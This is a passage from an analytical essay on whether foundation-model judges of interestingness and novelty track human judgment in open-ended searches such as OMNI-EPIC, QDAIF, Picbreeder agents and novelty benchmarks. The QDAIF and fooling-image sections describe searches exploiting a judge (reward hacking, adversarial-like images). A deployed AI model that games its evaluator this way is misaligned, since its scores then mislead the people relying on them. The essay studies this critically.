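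The assumption of success also hides mistakes about what the robot can do. In one of the tasks chosen to illustrate the run's variety, the robot must pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks on a building site and put them in bins, but the prompt for proposing tasks states that the robot cannot pick things up. The task's code counts any contact as a pick-up, so a robot could complete the task by pushing the objects.

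To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues converted every task to a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, laid a 50-by-50 grid over them and counted the occupied cells. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than a version without the archive and a version that was not asked for interesting tasks. The count doesn't use a judge, so it is more independent than a judge's verdict would be. But the embedding model that produced the vectors also selected the old tasks shown to the judge, so the system was already steering away from tasks that the model would place close to old ones.

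The statistical support is also weak. With only three runs per method, the exact form of the significance test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were not always significant. The version without interestingness lacked both the second judge and the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

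Removing the request for learnable tasks had a larger effect. When the prompt asked only for interesting, novel tasks in rich environments, the robot learned none of them. Choosing tasks by human-like interest was of little use here without also considering what the robot could learn.

### A progress score that depends on the judge

An existing measure of progress, the Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved (ANNECS), counts the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that the system eventually solved. To exclude dull tasks, Faldor and colleagues proposed ANNECS-OMNI, which adds the condition that a foundation model, shown the tasks already solved, must judge the new one interesting. The ANNECS-OMNI score rose throughout OMNI-EPIC's runs, and they concluded that the system kept creating "meaningfully new and interesting tasks without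 stagnation".

OMNI-EPIC's tasks had already passed a foundation model's test of interestingness before training. If that model overrates colourful descriptions, a similar model will probably overrate the same tasks when it computes the score, which will then rise just as it would if the judgments were accurate. Faldor and colleagues found that ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical for OMNI-EPIC, so the third condition removed no tasks. They read this as a sign that everything the robot learned was interesting, but the result would be the same if the two judgments shared the same errors.

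The circularity also affects the comparison with the version without a request for interesting tasks. No judge had screened that version's tasks, so a score based on a judge's preferences puts it at a disadvantage even if its tasks are equally good.

A judge that steers a search cannot also provide independent evidence that the search is going well. A useful test must be able to give a bad result when the judge is wrong, and the judge is least likely to detect its own errors. Using a different foundation model for the final score would help with errors peculiar to one model, but less with errors that several models share because they learned from similar text.

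Some of OMNI-EPIC's results do not depend on a judgment of what is interesting. It also beat the other versions on plain ANNECS, so it produced more tasks that the robot could learn. In another experiment, Faldor and colleagues gave the robot the same amount of training on each task, starting either from a skill it had learned on an earlier task or from scratch. The median success rate was 63.2% with the earlier skill and 36.8% without it, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This is direct but modest evidence that the archive contained stepping stones. It would also be evidence for the judge if an archive of tasks that the judge had rejected or never seen were less helpful, but Faldor and colleagues did not make that comparison.

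Faldor and colleagues had 50 human participants watch videos of the robot and decide whether it had completed its task. The participants agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. The researchers did not ask them whether the tasks were interesting, so the figure matters to the judge only indirectly. If the check is wrong about some tasks, the archive contains false information about what the robot can do, and every later verdict relies on that archive.

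### QDAIF: reading a score from probabilities

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing a judge against people. A quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions that differ in specified ways, instead of one best solution. In QDAIF, language models wrote short texts, rated them and sorted them. The texts were opinions about eating vegetables, ranging from negative to positive, and stories about a spy and a politician, ranging from horror to romance or from a tragic ending to a happy one.

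The system scores a text by asking the judge whether it is a good one on the required topic and comparing the probabilities the judge assigns to "yes" and "no". A simple version divides the probability of "yes" by the total for both answers, so a text given 0.72 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no" scores 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. The same method places a story on a scale from romance to horror. The scores are finely graded, but they measure how confident the model is that a text is good, which may differ from how good the text is.

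The archive is a row of 20 bins, running, for example, from pure horror to pure romance, or a grid of 100 bins when the search uses both genre and ending. In each round, the system picks a stored text at random and prompts a language model to write a similar one. The judge assigns the new text a quality score and a bin. Each bin keeps only the highest-scoring text found so far, so over 2,000 rounds this process selects much more strictly than OMNI-EPIC's yes-or-no filter.

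The designers also made some of the judgments themselves. They chose the scales, and they made the bins narrower towards the ends because changes in the model's probabilities did not match the changes readers noticed. When they tried a scale from heroic spy to heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a human writer would care about. The judge could not report this problem because its prompts covered only quality and the chosen scale.

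QDAIF clearly beat every simpler method by the judge's own scores. The measure was the sum of the best quality score in each bin, which is circular in the same way as ANNECS-OMNI. In a later experiment with poems, GPT-4 did the writing, rating and sorting. Its ratings of the same poem varied by no more than one point out of ten, but that shows only that the judge was consistent. For the opinions and stories, Bradley and colleagues also asked people.

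### Where the scores and the human ratings part

Six people rated texts from the final archives for quality on a five-point scale and sorted them into categories, without knowing which method had produced each text. Two people read each text, for a total of 280 ratings. The readers were co-authors and colleagues, so they may have shared the designers' taste.

The judge categorized texts well, agreeing with a reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed on a category other than neutral, the judge matched them 95% of the time. Quality was harder to measure, since the readers' own ratings differed by 0.9 points on average. Overall, texts that the judge scored higher also received higher ratings from people.

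But QDAIF's clear lead over the other methods nearly disappeared. The table's last column shows a combined score that is higher when a set has good texts in every category that readers could identify. Each row is based on only about 15 texts, so small differences mean little.

| How the texts were produced | Human quality rating (1 to 5) | Human quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 4.13 | 0.77 |
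| Same examples in shuffled order, no search | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| Random search | 3.30 | 0.61 |
| Search for the judge's quality score alone | 3.53 | 0.65 |
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.77 |
| QDAIF without hand-written examples | 2.23 | 0.38 |

People rated QDAIF's texts about as highly as texts from a fixed prompt with no search. QDAIF did better than the other searches, including the one that optimized only for the judge's quality score. So the judge's scores reflected some real differences in quality but overstated how much the search had achieved.

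The judge's scores also stopped tracking the human ratings at the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the search finds phrasings that earn high scores without being better to read. The search is meant to reach this range, and scores in it were not rare, because the designers had divided the texts into ranges of similar size.

A ceiling on the scores could also explain the weaker correlation at the top, even if no text had exploited the judge. A model can be almost certain that both a competent story and a superb one are good, so both would score close to 1, and the remaining differences between their scores may be noise.

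QDAIF normally starts from three hand-written examples per topic. For the last row of the table, Bradley and colleagues started it instead from texts that a model wrote without examples. The judge's overall scores were comparable, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. They suspect that the search had drifted to texts that were unlike the judge's training data and that it scored highly despite their poor quality. A ceiling on the scores cannot explain why people liked these texts so much less. The sample is small, and a different way of generating new texts raised the rating to 2.80. Still, this is the clearest sign in these experiments that a judge's scores agree less with human opinion as a search moves away from human examples.

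The alternatives to a language model did worse. Bradley and colleagues also scored opinion texts by how close their vectors were to the vector of a short description of the task. The highest-scoring texts became near copies of the description, and people rated them 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from the equivalent search with a language model as judge. So a language model may still be a much better judge than a similarity formula, even though it can be fooled.

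### Splitting a vague aim into checks

One response to unreliable verdicts is to ask the judge easier questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built a system in which a language model first splits a vague request into requirements that can be checked one by one. For a chart, the judge decides whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title, rather than whether it is good. A candidate's score is the fraction of requirements it meets. The better half of the candidates become parents of the next generation, and the writing model uses the judge's comments to decide what to fix.

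With only four candidates and three rounds, the system met 61.9% of the requirements in a set of software projects, compared with 39.9% for the best existing tool. On a test of complicated written instructions, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 72% to 95%. Some of that gain probably comes from the full system having several attempts and advice from a stronger model, GPT-4o, while the baseline was a single attempt by the small model that did the writing. On two other tests, of reasoning and of chart drawing, the same type of judge that the system uses gave the final scores, so those results are circular too.

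Narrower questions should make verdicts more consistent, and they leave less room for a general bias toward style. But they work better for judging novelty than worth, because nobody knows how to break down the question of whether a task will lead to further skills. The system also fixes its requirements before it produces the first candidate. That works for a chart someone has requested but not for an endless search, and Motwani and colleagues' list of criteria has the same limitation.

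### Keeping the true score out of the search

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, describe a design with an independent check that the other systems lack. They wanted to improve the program that controls a shopping agent, the software around a language model that decides which tools to use and how to respond to errors. The agent works in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives a true reward for each purchase. They developed a judge on clothing purchases, where it could learn from the true rewards, and then froze it. For 40 rounds, the frozen judge selected among rewritten programs on purchases other than clothing. Teng and colleagues used the true rewards for these purchases only after the search, to audit the result.

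The search raised the average true reward from 0.32 to 0.78 when it started from a simple program. A judge that followed fixed criteria reached 0.70, and the model that wrote the programs reached 0.61 when it chose among them itself. The three methods ranked in the same order on new purchases not used in the search. When the search started from a program already tuned on clothing, its advantage over the fixed criteria was smaller, 0.70 against 0.66.

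The audit also found that the judge with fixed criteria was less accurate on unfamiliar material, with its average error rising from 0.16 on clothing to 0.23 on other goods. Even so, the program it selected was on average only 0.008 below the best one available. Most of the error seems to have been the same for all the programs compared, so it had little effect on which one the judge chose.

This shift was mild, though, because the goods changed but the rule for a successful purchase stayed the same. A new kind of task may need a new standard of what is worthwhile, and there is no hidden reward to check that standard against.

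All of these searches also stayed close to subjects that people often write about, such as mining and crafting, kitchens, obstacle courses, spy stories and shopping. For such subjects, a foundation model can save designers from writing down what they find interesting, and agents learn more as a result. None of the experiments sent a search somewhere without human precedent and checked the judge's verdicts there. The judge was most clearly wrong in the two experiments that came closest, one with an agent that did not know synonyms and the other with a text search that had no human examples.

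## Image searches compared with a human record

Images are convenient for checking a judge because people can assess a picture in seconds, and because one kind of image search has a record of what the public chose when no model was involved. Researchers have also used neural networks to judge evolved images since at least the 1990s, and a failure one group reported in 2014 appeared again in 2026.

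### Confident labels for unrecognizable pictures

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseball. The archive had one place for each category and, as in QDAIF, kept only the best artifact found so far in each place. An image's score was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that category.

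The researchers hoped for recognizable pictures. After 5,000 generations the classifier's median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but most of the images were abstract patterns that nobody would have identified without being told the category. The patterns still contained features of their categories. The "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The classifier had learned which features distinguish each category from the others, so an image could score highly with those features and without the rest of the object. Many images repeated the same feature many times, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly.

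Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its categories, while the photographs it learned from occupy only a small part of that space. An image can lie deep inside the "starfish" region and still be far from every photograph of a starfish. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could lower its confidence in improbable images, but a classifier makes no such estimate. A search that rewards confidence can therefore end up far from the training photographs, as the selection argument predicts.

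The search drew its images with compositional pattern-producing networks, small networks that compute the colour of each pixel from its position and so tend to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to Picbreeder, the image-breeding website, had used the same method to evolve recognizable faces and animals, so the method itself did not prevent the search from finding recognizable images. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of the Picbreeder images to the classifier, its top label was often related to the name the human breeder had chosen. People and the classifier could therefore both recognize some images, but a search guided only by the classifier mostly found others.

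The researchers also tried two fixes. The first scored each image by the average confidence of three classifiers with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the search had still found images that scored at least 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories. The three classifiers were trained on the same photographs and evidently shared many errors.

The second repair, retraining the classifier with 9,000 of the fooling images in their own category, worked much better. The median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the fooling category. It had learned to reject a style of drawing, so as the judge of a search it would have thrown out most of the pictures that people had valued. Retraining helped less with a smaller classifier of handwritten digits, which new images still fooled after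 15 rounds.

### The Innovation Engine

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also used this design to generate art, under the name Innovation Engine. According to Lehman, Risi and Clune's *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, it had the same 1,000 places, the same way of drawing and the same reward for the classifier's confidence. Yet they report that many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects and that the work won an award at a competitive university art show. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* singles out a skull and a butterfly as immediately recognizable.

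These reports conflict less than they seem to. Some of the fooling images, including a matchstick and a pair of sunglasses, also made sense once a viewer knew the category, and an art museum accepted images from that project too. A few rows of red stitching can make a good picture even if they don't look much like a baseball. But high confidence did not distinguish good pictures from meaningless ones, so people still had to choose the good ones.

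Lehman and colleagues tested the connection with human opinion more directly. They extended the engine to three-dimensional objects, which the classifier had to recognize from six angles, and recruited 23 people for an online survey. Each of the 20 questions named a category and showed three evolved objects: one that the classifier had placed in the category with over 95% confidence, one with about 20%, and one that it had confidently placed in a different category. People ranked the objects by resemblance to the named category. Their rankings generally followed the classifier's, and the object from the wrong category never came first.

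This agreement is real, but it is about an easier question than whether the images are interesting. People in the survey knew what to look for, and the survey drew on categories in which the search had already succeeded. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the engine uses a fixed notion of what is interesting and why. It can find better images for its 1,000 categories, but it has no place to store an image that fits none of them. Clune told Vice that a real breakthrough would need networks that learn without labels.

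### Novelty in a model's representation

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) dropped the fixed categories in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. Their system, ASAL, searches among simulated worlds, such as grids of cells or flocks of bird-like objects, for ones that keep producing new images. Its judge is CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP converts each image into a vector instead of giving a verdict in words, and ASAL computes novelty from the vectors.

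Let θ stand for the rules of a world and v(T) for the vector of its image at time T. ASAL looks for the rules

θ* = arg min E_T [ max ⟨v(T), v(T′)⟩ ], with the maximum over all T′ < T,

where ⟨ , ⟩ measures how similar two vectors are. For each moment, the formula finds the earlier moment that looked most like it. It then averages those similarities over time and picks the world with the lowest average, which is the world that repeats itself least. This is close to Lehman and Stanley's novelty formula with a single nearest neighbour. The world's own past serves as the archive, and CLIP's representation replaces the designer's description of behaviour.

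Kumar and colleagues applied the formula to a family of worlds that includes Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. That makes 18 cases, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of rules, few enough to score them all. The highest-scoring worlds neither stopped changing nor became chaotic, and the Game of Life, which has fascinated people since 1970, scored in the top 5%.

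The Game of Life's rank is the clearest comparison with an established human preference, but it is a lenient test because the top 5% contains about 13,000 worlds. One famous example cannot show whether people would find the others interesting. In another experiment, the researchers searched for a varied set of worlds and replaced CLIP with a different vision model or with raw pixels. They judged by eye that the results from both vision models were closer to human ideas of diversity than the results from pixels. The claim that worlds that are novel by CLIP's measure are also novel to people otherwise depends on earlier findings that such models represent images somewhat as people do.

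The choice of worlds probably helped as well. Kumar and colleagues left one very flexible kind of world out of this search because they suspected it might not produce meaningful structure. In the grid worlds, simple rules limit the kinds of novelty that are possible, as the walls did in the robot's maze.

### A baseline on ordinary photographs

*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o predicts human interest in ordinary images, which is useful to know before asking how a model judges evolved ones. The study compared GPT-4o with paid online workers on 1,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

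Rating photographs one at a time barely distinguished between them. Where at least four of five workers agreed, they called 99.9% of the photographs interesting, and GPT-4o also called nearly all of them interesting. So the researchers formed 2,500 pairs and asked which photograph was more interesting. They showed each pair to GPT-4o in both orders and discarded the 36% of pairs for which it picked the second photograph both times.

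On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 73.8% where at least four of the five workers made the same choice and 56.5% where they were more divided. If the discarded verdicts matched the majority half the time, the overall figure would fall to about 60%. GPT-4o was the best predictor available, but only by a small margin. On the pairs with a clear human preference, an older model trained on what Flickr users mark as favourites reached 69.6%, and choosing the photograph with more comments reached 68.0%.

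Some of the disagreements followed a pattern in which GPT-4o favoured vivid colours and action in scenes that people passed over. It also agreed more often with a model trained to predict beauty (75.1%) than with the workers (73.8%), though the difference is small.

For an open-ended search, it may matter more that a frozen judge's answers vary less than people's do. The workers reached a clear preference on only 56.3% of the pairs, whereas GPT-4o gave the same answer nearly every time on 95.5%. Abdullahu and Grabner tried to vary its answers by telling it to respond as a man or a woman, in one of two age groups, from North America or Africa. All eight combinations gave identical answers on the 116 pairs they could compare.

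A judge that always chooses like the average person could score well in this study and still be a poor substitute for a crowd, because a thousand people who each pursue something different will explore an archive more widely than one person who visits it a thousand times.

### Vision-language models play Picbreeder

The Picbreeder website ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors started from a published image or from random ones, picked the offspring they liked for as many generations as they wanted, and published the result for others to continue. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Most of their experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

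A session begins with a sample of 100 images from the archive, 20 each of the top-rated, the best recent, the most often continued, the latest and randomly chosen images. The agent picks one to branch from or starts from scratch. It then sees 15 candidate images and selects one or more as parents of the next 15. It can also switch colour on and off and adjust how strongly the offspring vary. After 20 generations it must publish one image with a title. Fresh copies of the model rate samples of the archive from 1 to 5, and these ratings determine which images later agents are shown as top-rated.

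Each run produced 2,000 images, one per session, and Earle and colleagues repeated every setting with six random seeds. Their human record contains 9,758 published images and the ancestry of each. The record is in order of publication, so the researchers could also compare the two kinds of archive as they grew.

Human visitors could follow whatever caught their eye, but the agents' instructions told them to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This difference affects how to read the results. The agents had no target image and no definition of progress, as *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) emphasises in a summary published by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, but they did have the general aim of producing familiar images.

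The researchers also fixed the length of sessions. Half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, and one lasted 765. When the agents could decide, they published quickly and often, apparently treating each small variation on a picture they liked as worth sharing. They did this even after a warning and when they could see the whole session, so they were poor at judging whether something was new enough to keep.

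### Four measures of an archive

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures. One of these, semantic recall, tests whether an archive contains pictures of common things. A model places the images and 1,824 nouns in the same vector space, and the score is the average of how well each noun matches its closest image.

Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread out. An algorithm selects 100 images that are as different from each other as possible, then finds the smallest radius at which equal spheres centered on them contain the whole archive. That radius is the score. Semantic coverage applies the same procedure to Gemini 2.5 Pro's one-sentence descriptions of the images.

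The last measure, tree balance, is based on the archive's family tree. It is low when many images descend from a few parents and high when branching is even. Unlike the other measures, it does not rely on a model. A higher value is not necessarily better, since choosing parents at random gives the most even tree.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
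|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Default agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Default agent, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agent with a memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Agents with 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default agent closes about three quarters of the gap between random choice and people on semantic recall, so its selections do lead to recognizable things, as it was instructed. It scores almost the same as random choice on the two measures of coverage, so its judgement did not make the archive more varied.

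### Favourite parents and small steps

One habit behind this result, reflected in the low tree balance, is that the agents kept branching from the same images and rarely started afresh. The archives filled with dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. Replacing a quarter of the agents' selection steps with random actions raised both kinds of coverage without reducing recall, but more randomness made the pictures less legible. Even when every step within a session was random, and the agents chose only which image to branch from and how to rate the archive, they concentrated on a few favourites. Earle and colleagues consider this favouritism a possible barrier to using such models to drive an open-ended search.

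The agents also seemed to move in smaller conceptual steps. Both archives contain a car, and the researchers traced the ancestry of each. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), an interactive page by Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, lists the titles the agents gave the images in their line. It started with "Chrome Bird" and "Driver's Seat", passed through a dashboard, an insignia and a hood ornament, and ended with three chrome cars in a row. Most of these are already cars or parts of cars. The human line looks much more like a series of stepping stones, since nobody looking for a car would have kept the frog. But the researchers picked out this one pair of lineages and did not measure the size of steps across the archives.

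Some of the repetition was due to the default agent's limited memory rather than poor taste. The agent could see only the current step and the one before it, so when it chose an image to publish, it could no longer see the archive sample to check whether the image was new. Human visitors remembered some of what they had seen.

More memory mostly did not help the agents. With no memory, they published many duplicates, and semantic coverage fell to 0.632. One earlier step raised it to the default's 0.696. With two earlier steps, recall and both kinds of coverage fell again, and with ten they were lower than with random choice.

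Several of the ten-step runs filled up with nearly photorealistic soda can lids. In the run that the interactive page replays, every image on the top-rated list was a can lid with an average rating of 5.00, the maximum. The raters were fresh copies of the model with no memory of making the lids, but they had the same preferences. The next agents saw more lids because of these ratings.

Agents that remembered the whole session, including the archive sample, recovered to a semantic coverage of 0.697, the same as the default, but with lower recall. Their prompt also told them to explain how their image differed from the most similar one in the archive, and that instruction may have caused the recovery. Either way, keeping a sample of the archive in context did not bring them to the human level. This counts somewhat against Faldor and colleagues' hope that a growing archive in the prompt will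 keep a frozen judge valid, although a hundred images and a long chat history are a crude way to present an archive.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on semantic recall and in the researchers' visual assessment, and kept selecting mushroom-like forms. Two smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two open Qwen models collapsed into it completely. Later models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that each new release will be a better judge.

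### A thousand personas

The most successful remedy was to give the agents different tastes. Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 short personality traits and added one at random to the prompt for each session. One agent prefers images that evoke campfire smoke, another behaves like a plumber looking for leaks, and a third has a short attention span and often starts again.

With 1,000 personas, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.665, most of the way to the human figure of 0.681, and semantic coverage slightly exceeded the human level. By contrast, the demographic labels in Abdullahu and Grabner's study did not change GPT-4o's choices. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason for the contrast is that a trait such as a love of campfire smoke indicates what to look for in a way that an age and a continent do not.

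The number of personas also mattered. With only 10, coverage did not improve noticeably. The researchers suggest that each persona found its own earlier work in the archive sample and continued it. One persona, looking for the colour of terracotta, filled part of an archive with nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personas and 2,000 sessions, each persona appears only about twice, so an agent nearly always has to start from a picture made to another persona's taste. That may be closer to what happened on the original site.

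### Noise that scores as meaning

Between 10 and 20% of the images in the archives with 1,000 personas were dense, mostly grey patterns that people cannot interpret. The other settings hardly ever produced such images. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are images made to mislead a model, though nobody intended these to mislead. On their interactive page, they also compare them to the fooling images of a decade earlier. Both sets of images were drawn with the same method, and in both cases a network selected which images to keep.

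The personas are a plausible explanation. An agent role-playing a search for "jealousy" or the smell of cinnamon has no clear picture to aim for, and it can easily find what it was told to look for in a dense pattern. The next agent can find something else in the same pattern. The researchers suspect that some of these images became hubs, which one agent after another adjusted to suit its own trait.

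These noisy archives had the highest semantic coverage in the study. The measure is meant to count distinct meanings, but it is calculated from captions. A model that sees a different object in each patch of noise will write a different caption for each. A small number of images is enough to determine the score. Given how the algorithm picks its 100 images, a radius of 0.734 requires only 101 captions that are all at least that far apart. In an archive of 2,000 images, 10 to 20% is 200 to 400 images, so the noise alone could supply those captions.

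The noisy images may have inflated the semantic diversity score, but this isn't certain because Earle and colleagues did not report the score without them. The rise in visual coverage comes from a different model that reads no captions. But Sakana AI's statement that diverse populations "approached or matched the human archive" on semantic diversity rests on the measure that the noise is most likely to have inflated. The same model selected the images and wrote the captions, so it had already treated the images as meaningful. The researchers propose captioning each image several times, since captions of a meaningless pattern should vary more than captions of a fox. Recomputing the score without the noisy images would be another simple check.

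### How far the comparison reaches

This experiment has an advantage over the searches in OMNI-EPIC and QDAIF because there is a record of what people did with the same tools. But that record is a single history, and nobody can rerun Picbreeder with six seeds, so we can't tell whether a human score of 0.730 is typical or whether the difference from 0.734 means anything. The human record also comes from a larger and longer process, in which people came and went over eight years and stopped when they were satisfied or bored. Agents that must publish after exactly 20 generations will sometimes publish unfinished work, which lowers the quality of their archive for reasons unrelated to their taste.

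Three of the four measures depend on models that learned from human images and text. Semantic recall increases with pictures of things that already have names, so an image of something truly new would add nothing to it. The measures also capture little of the difference that the researchers see. The researchers describe the human archive as more evocative and more refined, but its semantic recall is only 0.002 higher than the default agent's and equal to that of agents with 100 personas.

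One comparison does not depend on a model's opinion of the finished picture. Earle and colleagues took a skull that the agents had evolved and changed the weights of its drawing network one at a time. In a similar skull from the human archive, changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye, which makes that skull a promising starting point for further pictures. In a copy of the human skull produced by ordinary training, the same changes wrecked the image. The agents' skull was in between: it changed smoothly and remained a skull, but no weight controlled a nameable feature. This comparison comes closer to testing an image's worth than any coverage score does, because it concerns what the image could lead to. However, it involves only one skull of each kind, and the agents' skull came from one of the smaller Gemini models, whose archive was mostly psychedelic patterns.

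The experiment also covers only images and only some kinds of distance from the training data. Evolved patterns look unlike photographs, but the agents were looking for foxes, cars and skulls, which are familiar subjects. The clearest failures, the can lids and the noise, came from repeated selection by the same judge. The experiment does not show how the agents would have treated a valuable image of an unfamiliar kind.

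Most importantly, nobody has asked people to rate the agents' images. The researchers themselves judged the human archive to be better, and they knew which archive was which. Earle and colleagues suggest bringing people back, either to judge the images or to use the site again. The second option would be especially informative because visitors could start from either archive without knowing its origin. The pictures they chose to continue, and what they made from them, would show which archive holds the better stepping stones.

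## Novelty verdicts on research ideas tested against human verdicts

People have not yet rated the agents' images, but they have rated thousands of research ideas. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, in which several experts comment on each paper's originality. In 2026, several groups used these reviews, or recruited their own experts, to test whether language models judge the novelty of ideas as people do. Automated research systems already rely on language models' novelty verdicts to decide which ideas to pursue.

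### Models that rarely call an idea "not novel"

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark, RINoBench, from ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still scored novelty separately. They averaged the reviewers' scores, converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative), and used a language model to condense each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. The benchmark contains 1,381 ideas, with an average of about 25 related papers each. The model under test reads the idea and the titles and abstracts of the related papers, then gives a score and a justification.

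Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. Most answers were 3 or 4, and no model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas whose correct score was 1. The scores were off by about one point on average. The best model had an average error of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.86 a program would get by always answering 3.

The main measure, macro-F1, penalises this habit. For each score, F1 combines precision (the share of ideas given that score that deserved it) with recall (the share of ideas deserving that score that received it):

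F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the possible scores, written here out of 100. The 15 ideas that deserve a 1 therefore together count as much as the 87 that deserve a 3. The best model, GPT-5, reached 17.2, while random guessing that used each score as often as the reviewers did would reach about 20.

As the filter in a search, a judge like this would remove almost nothing, much like OMNI-EPIC's.

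The models' written reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same mismatch in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose macro-F1 ranged from 15 to 17. One idea, using neural networks to learn Green's functions (a tool for solving differential equations), had the lowest novelty score because the approach already existed. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote that the core components were well established, but it called the result a "somewhat novel synthesis" and gave it a 3.

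### Correcting the pull toward the middle

Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect, and they designed a correction to extract it. The model first reasons about the idea, with the five novelty levels described in words instead of numbers. A small classifier then predicts the level from the model's internal activations. The program inserts the description of that level into the model's output, and the model writes a justification for it. The researchers train only the classifier, on RINoBench's 1,104 training ideas.

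They tested this on nine open models and report an average relative improvement of 22.3% over the best alternative method. Macro-F1 rose by about four points, from roughly 18 to 22, with individual models scoring between 20.0 and 25.2. On average, the corrected judges scored about two points higher than random guessing at the right frequencies, and their average error did not improve.

Even this gain may be weak evidence of hidden knowledge. A classifier that learns from reviewers' scores also learns how often each score occurs, and using all five scores is enough to raise macro-F1. Schopf and colleagues also chose when to read the activations by comparing several points on the same test ideas they report results for. They settled on the end of the reasoning, which usually did best. Reading the activations at the start of the reasoning gave an average of about 20, the level of guessing.

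Another, simpler explanation for the mismatch between reasons and scores is that a model and a reviewer can list the same points but weigh them differently. The hard part of judging novelty is deciding whether a combination of known parts is new enough, so a good list of reasons does not show that the model had internally reached the right verdict.

Bunched scores could still guide a search if they ranked the ideas correctly, because the search could keep the highest-scoring ones. Asking a judge to choose between two ideas tests the ranking more directly.

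### Same pairs, different verdicts

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of novelty on ideas from ICLR 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Reviewers no longer scored novelty separately, so the researchers used a language model to find review passages that affirm or dispute a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with the language model on 47 of 50 passages.

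A paper counted as novel only if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel and 145 less novel papers, and the judges read each as an abstract without experimental results.

The human-only test pairs each novel idea with a less novel one from the same area. The mixed test pairs it with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the research area and one attempt. The researchers assume that the generated idea is always the less novel one. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including 25 that a strong judge had gotten wrong.

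Each judge compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and its verdict was the idea it chose more often. Ties counted as errors.

Two of the prompts were nearly identical. One told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. The other just asked which idea was novel. With the reviewers mentioned, GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 144 of the 154 mixed pairs, or 93.5%. Without them, it chose the human idea in 63 pairs, or 40.9%, which is 52.6 percentage points less accurate. It chose the generated idea in 76 of the remaining pairs and tied on 15.

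The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the human ideas are more novel, but the instability of GPT-5.4's verdicts does not. Switching between two prompts changed its verdict on 86 pairs and the number of correct verdicts by 81. If it picks different winners for the same pair, one of the verdicts must be wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Even if every label were backwards, the number of correct verdicts would still differ by 70 between the two prompts.

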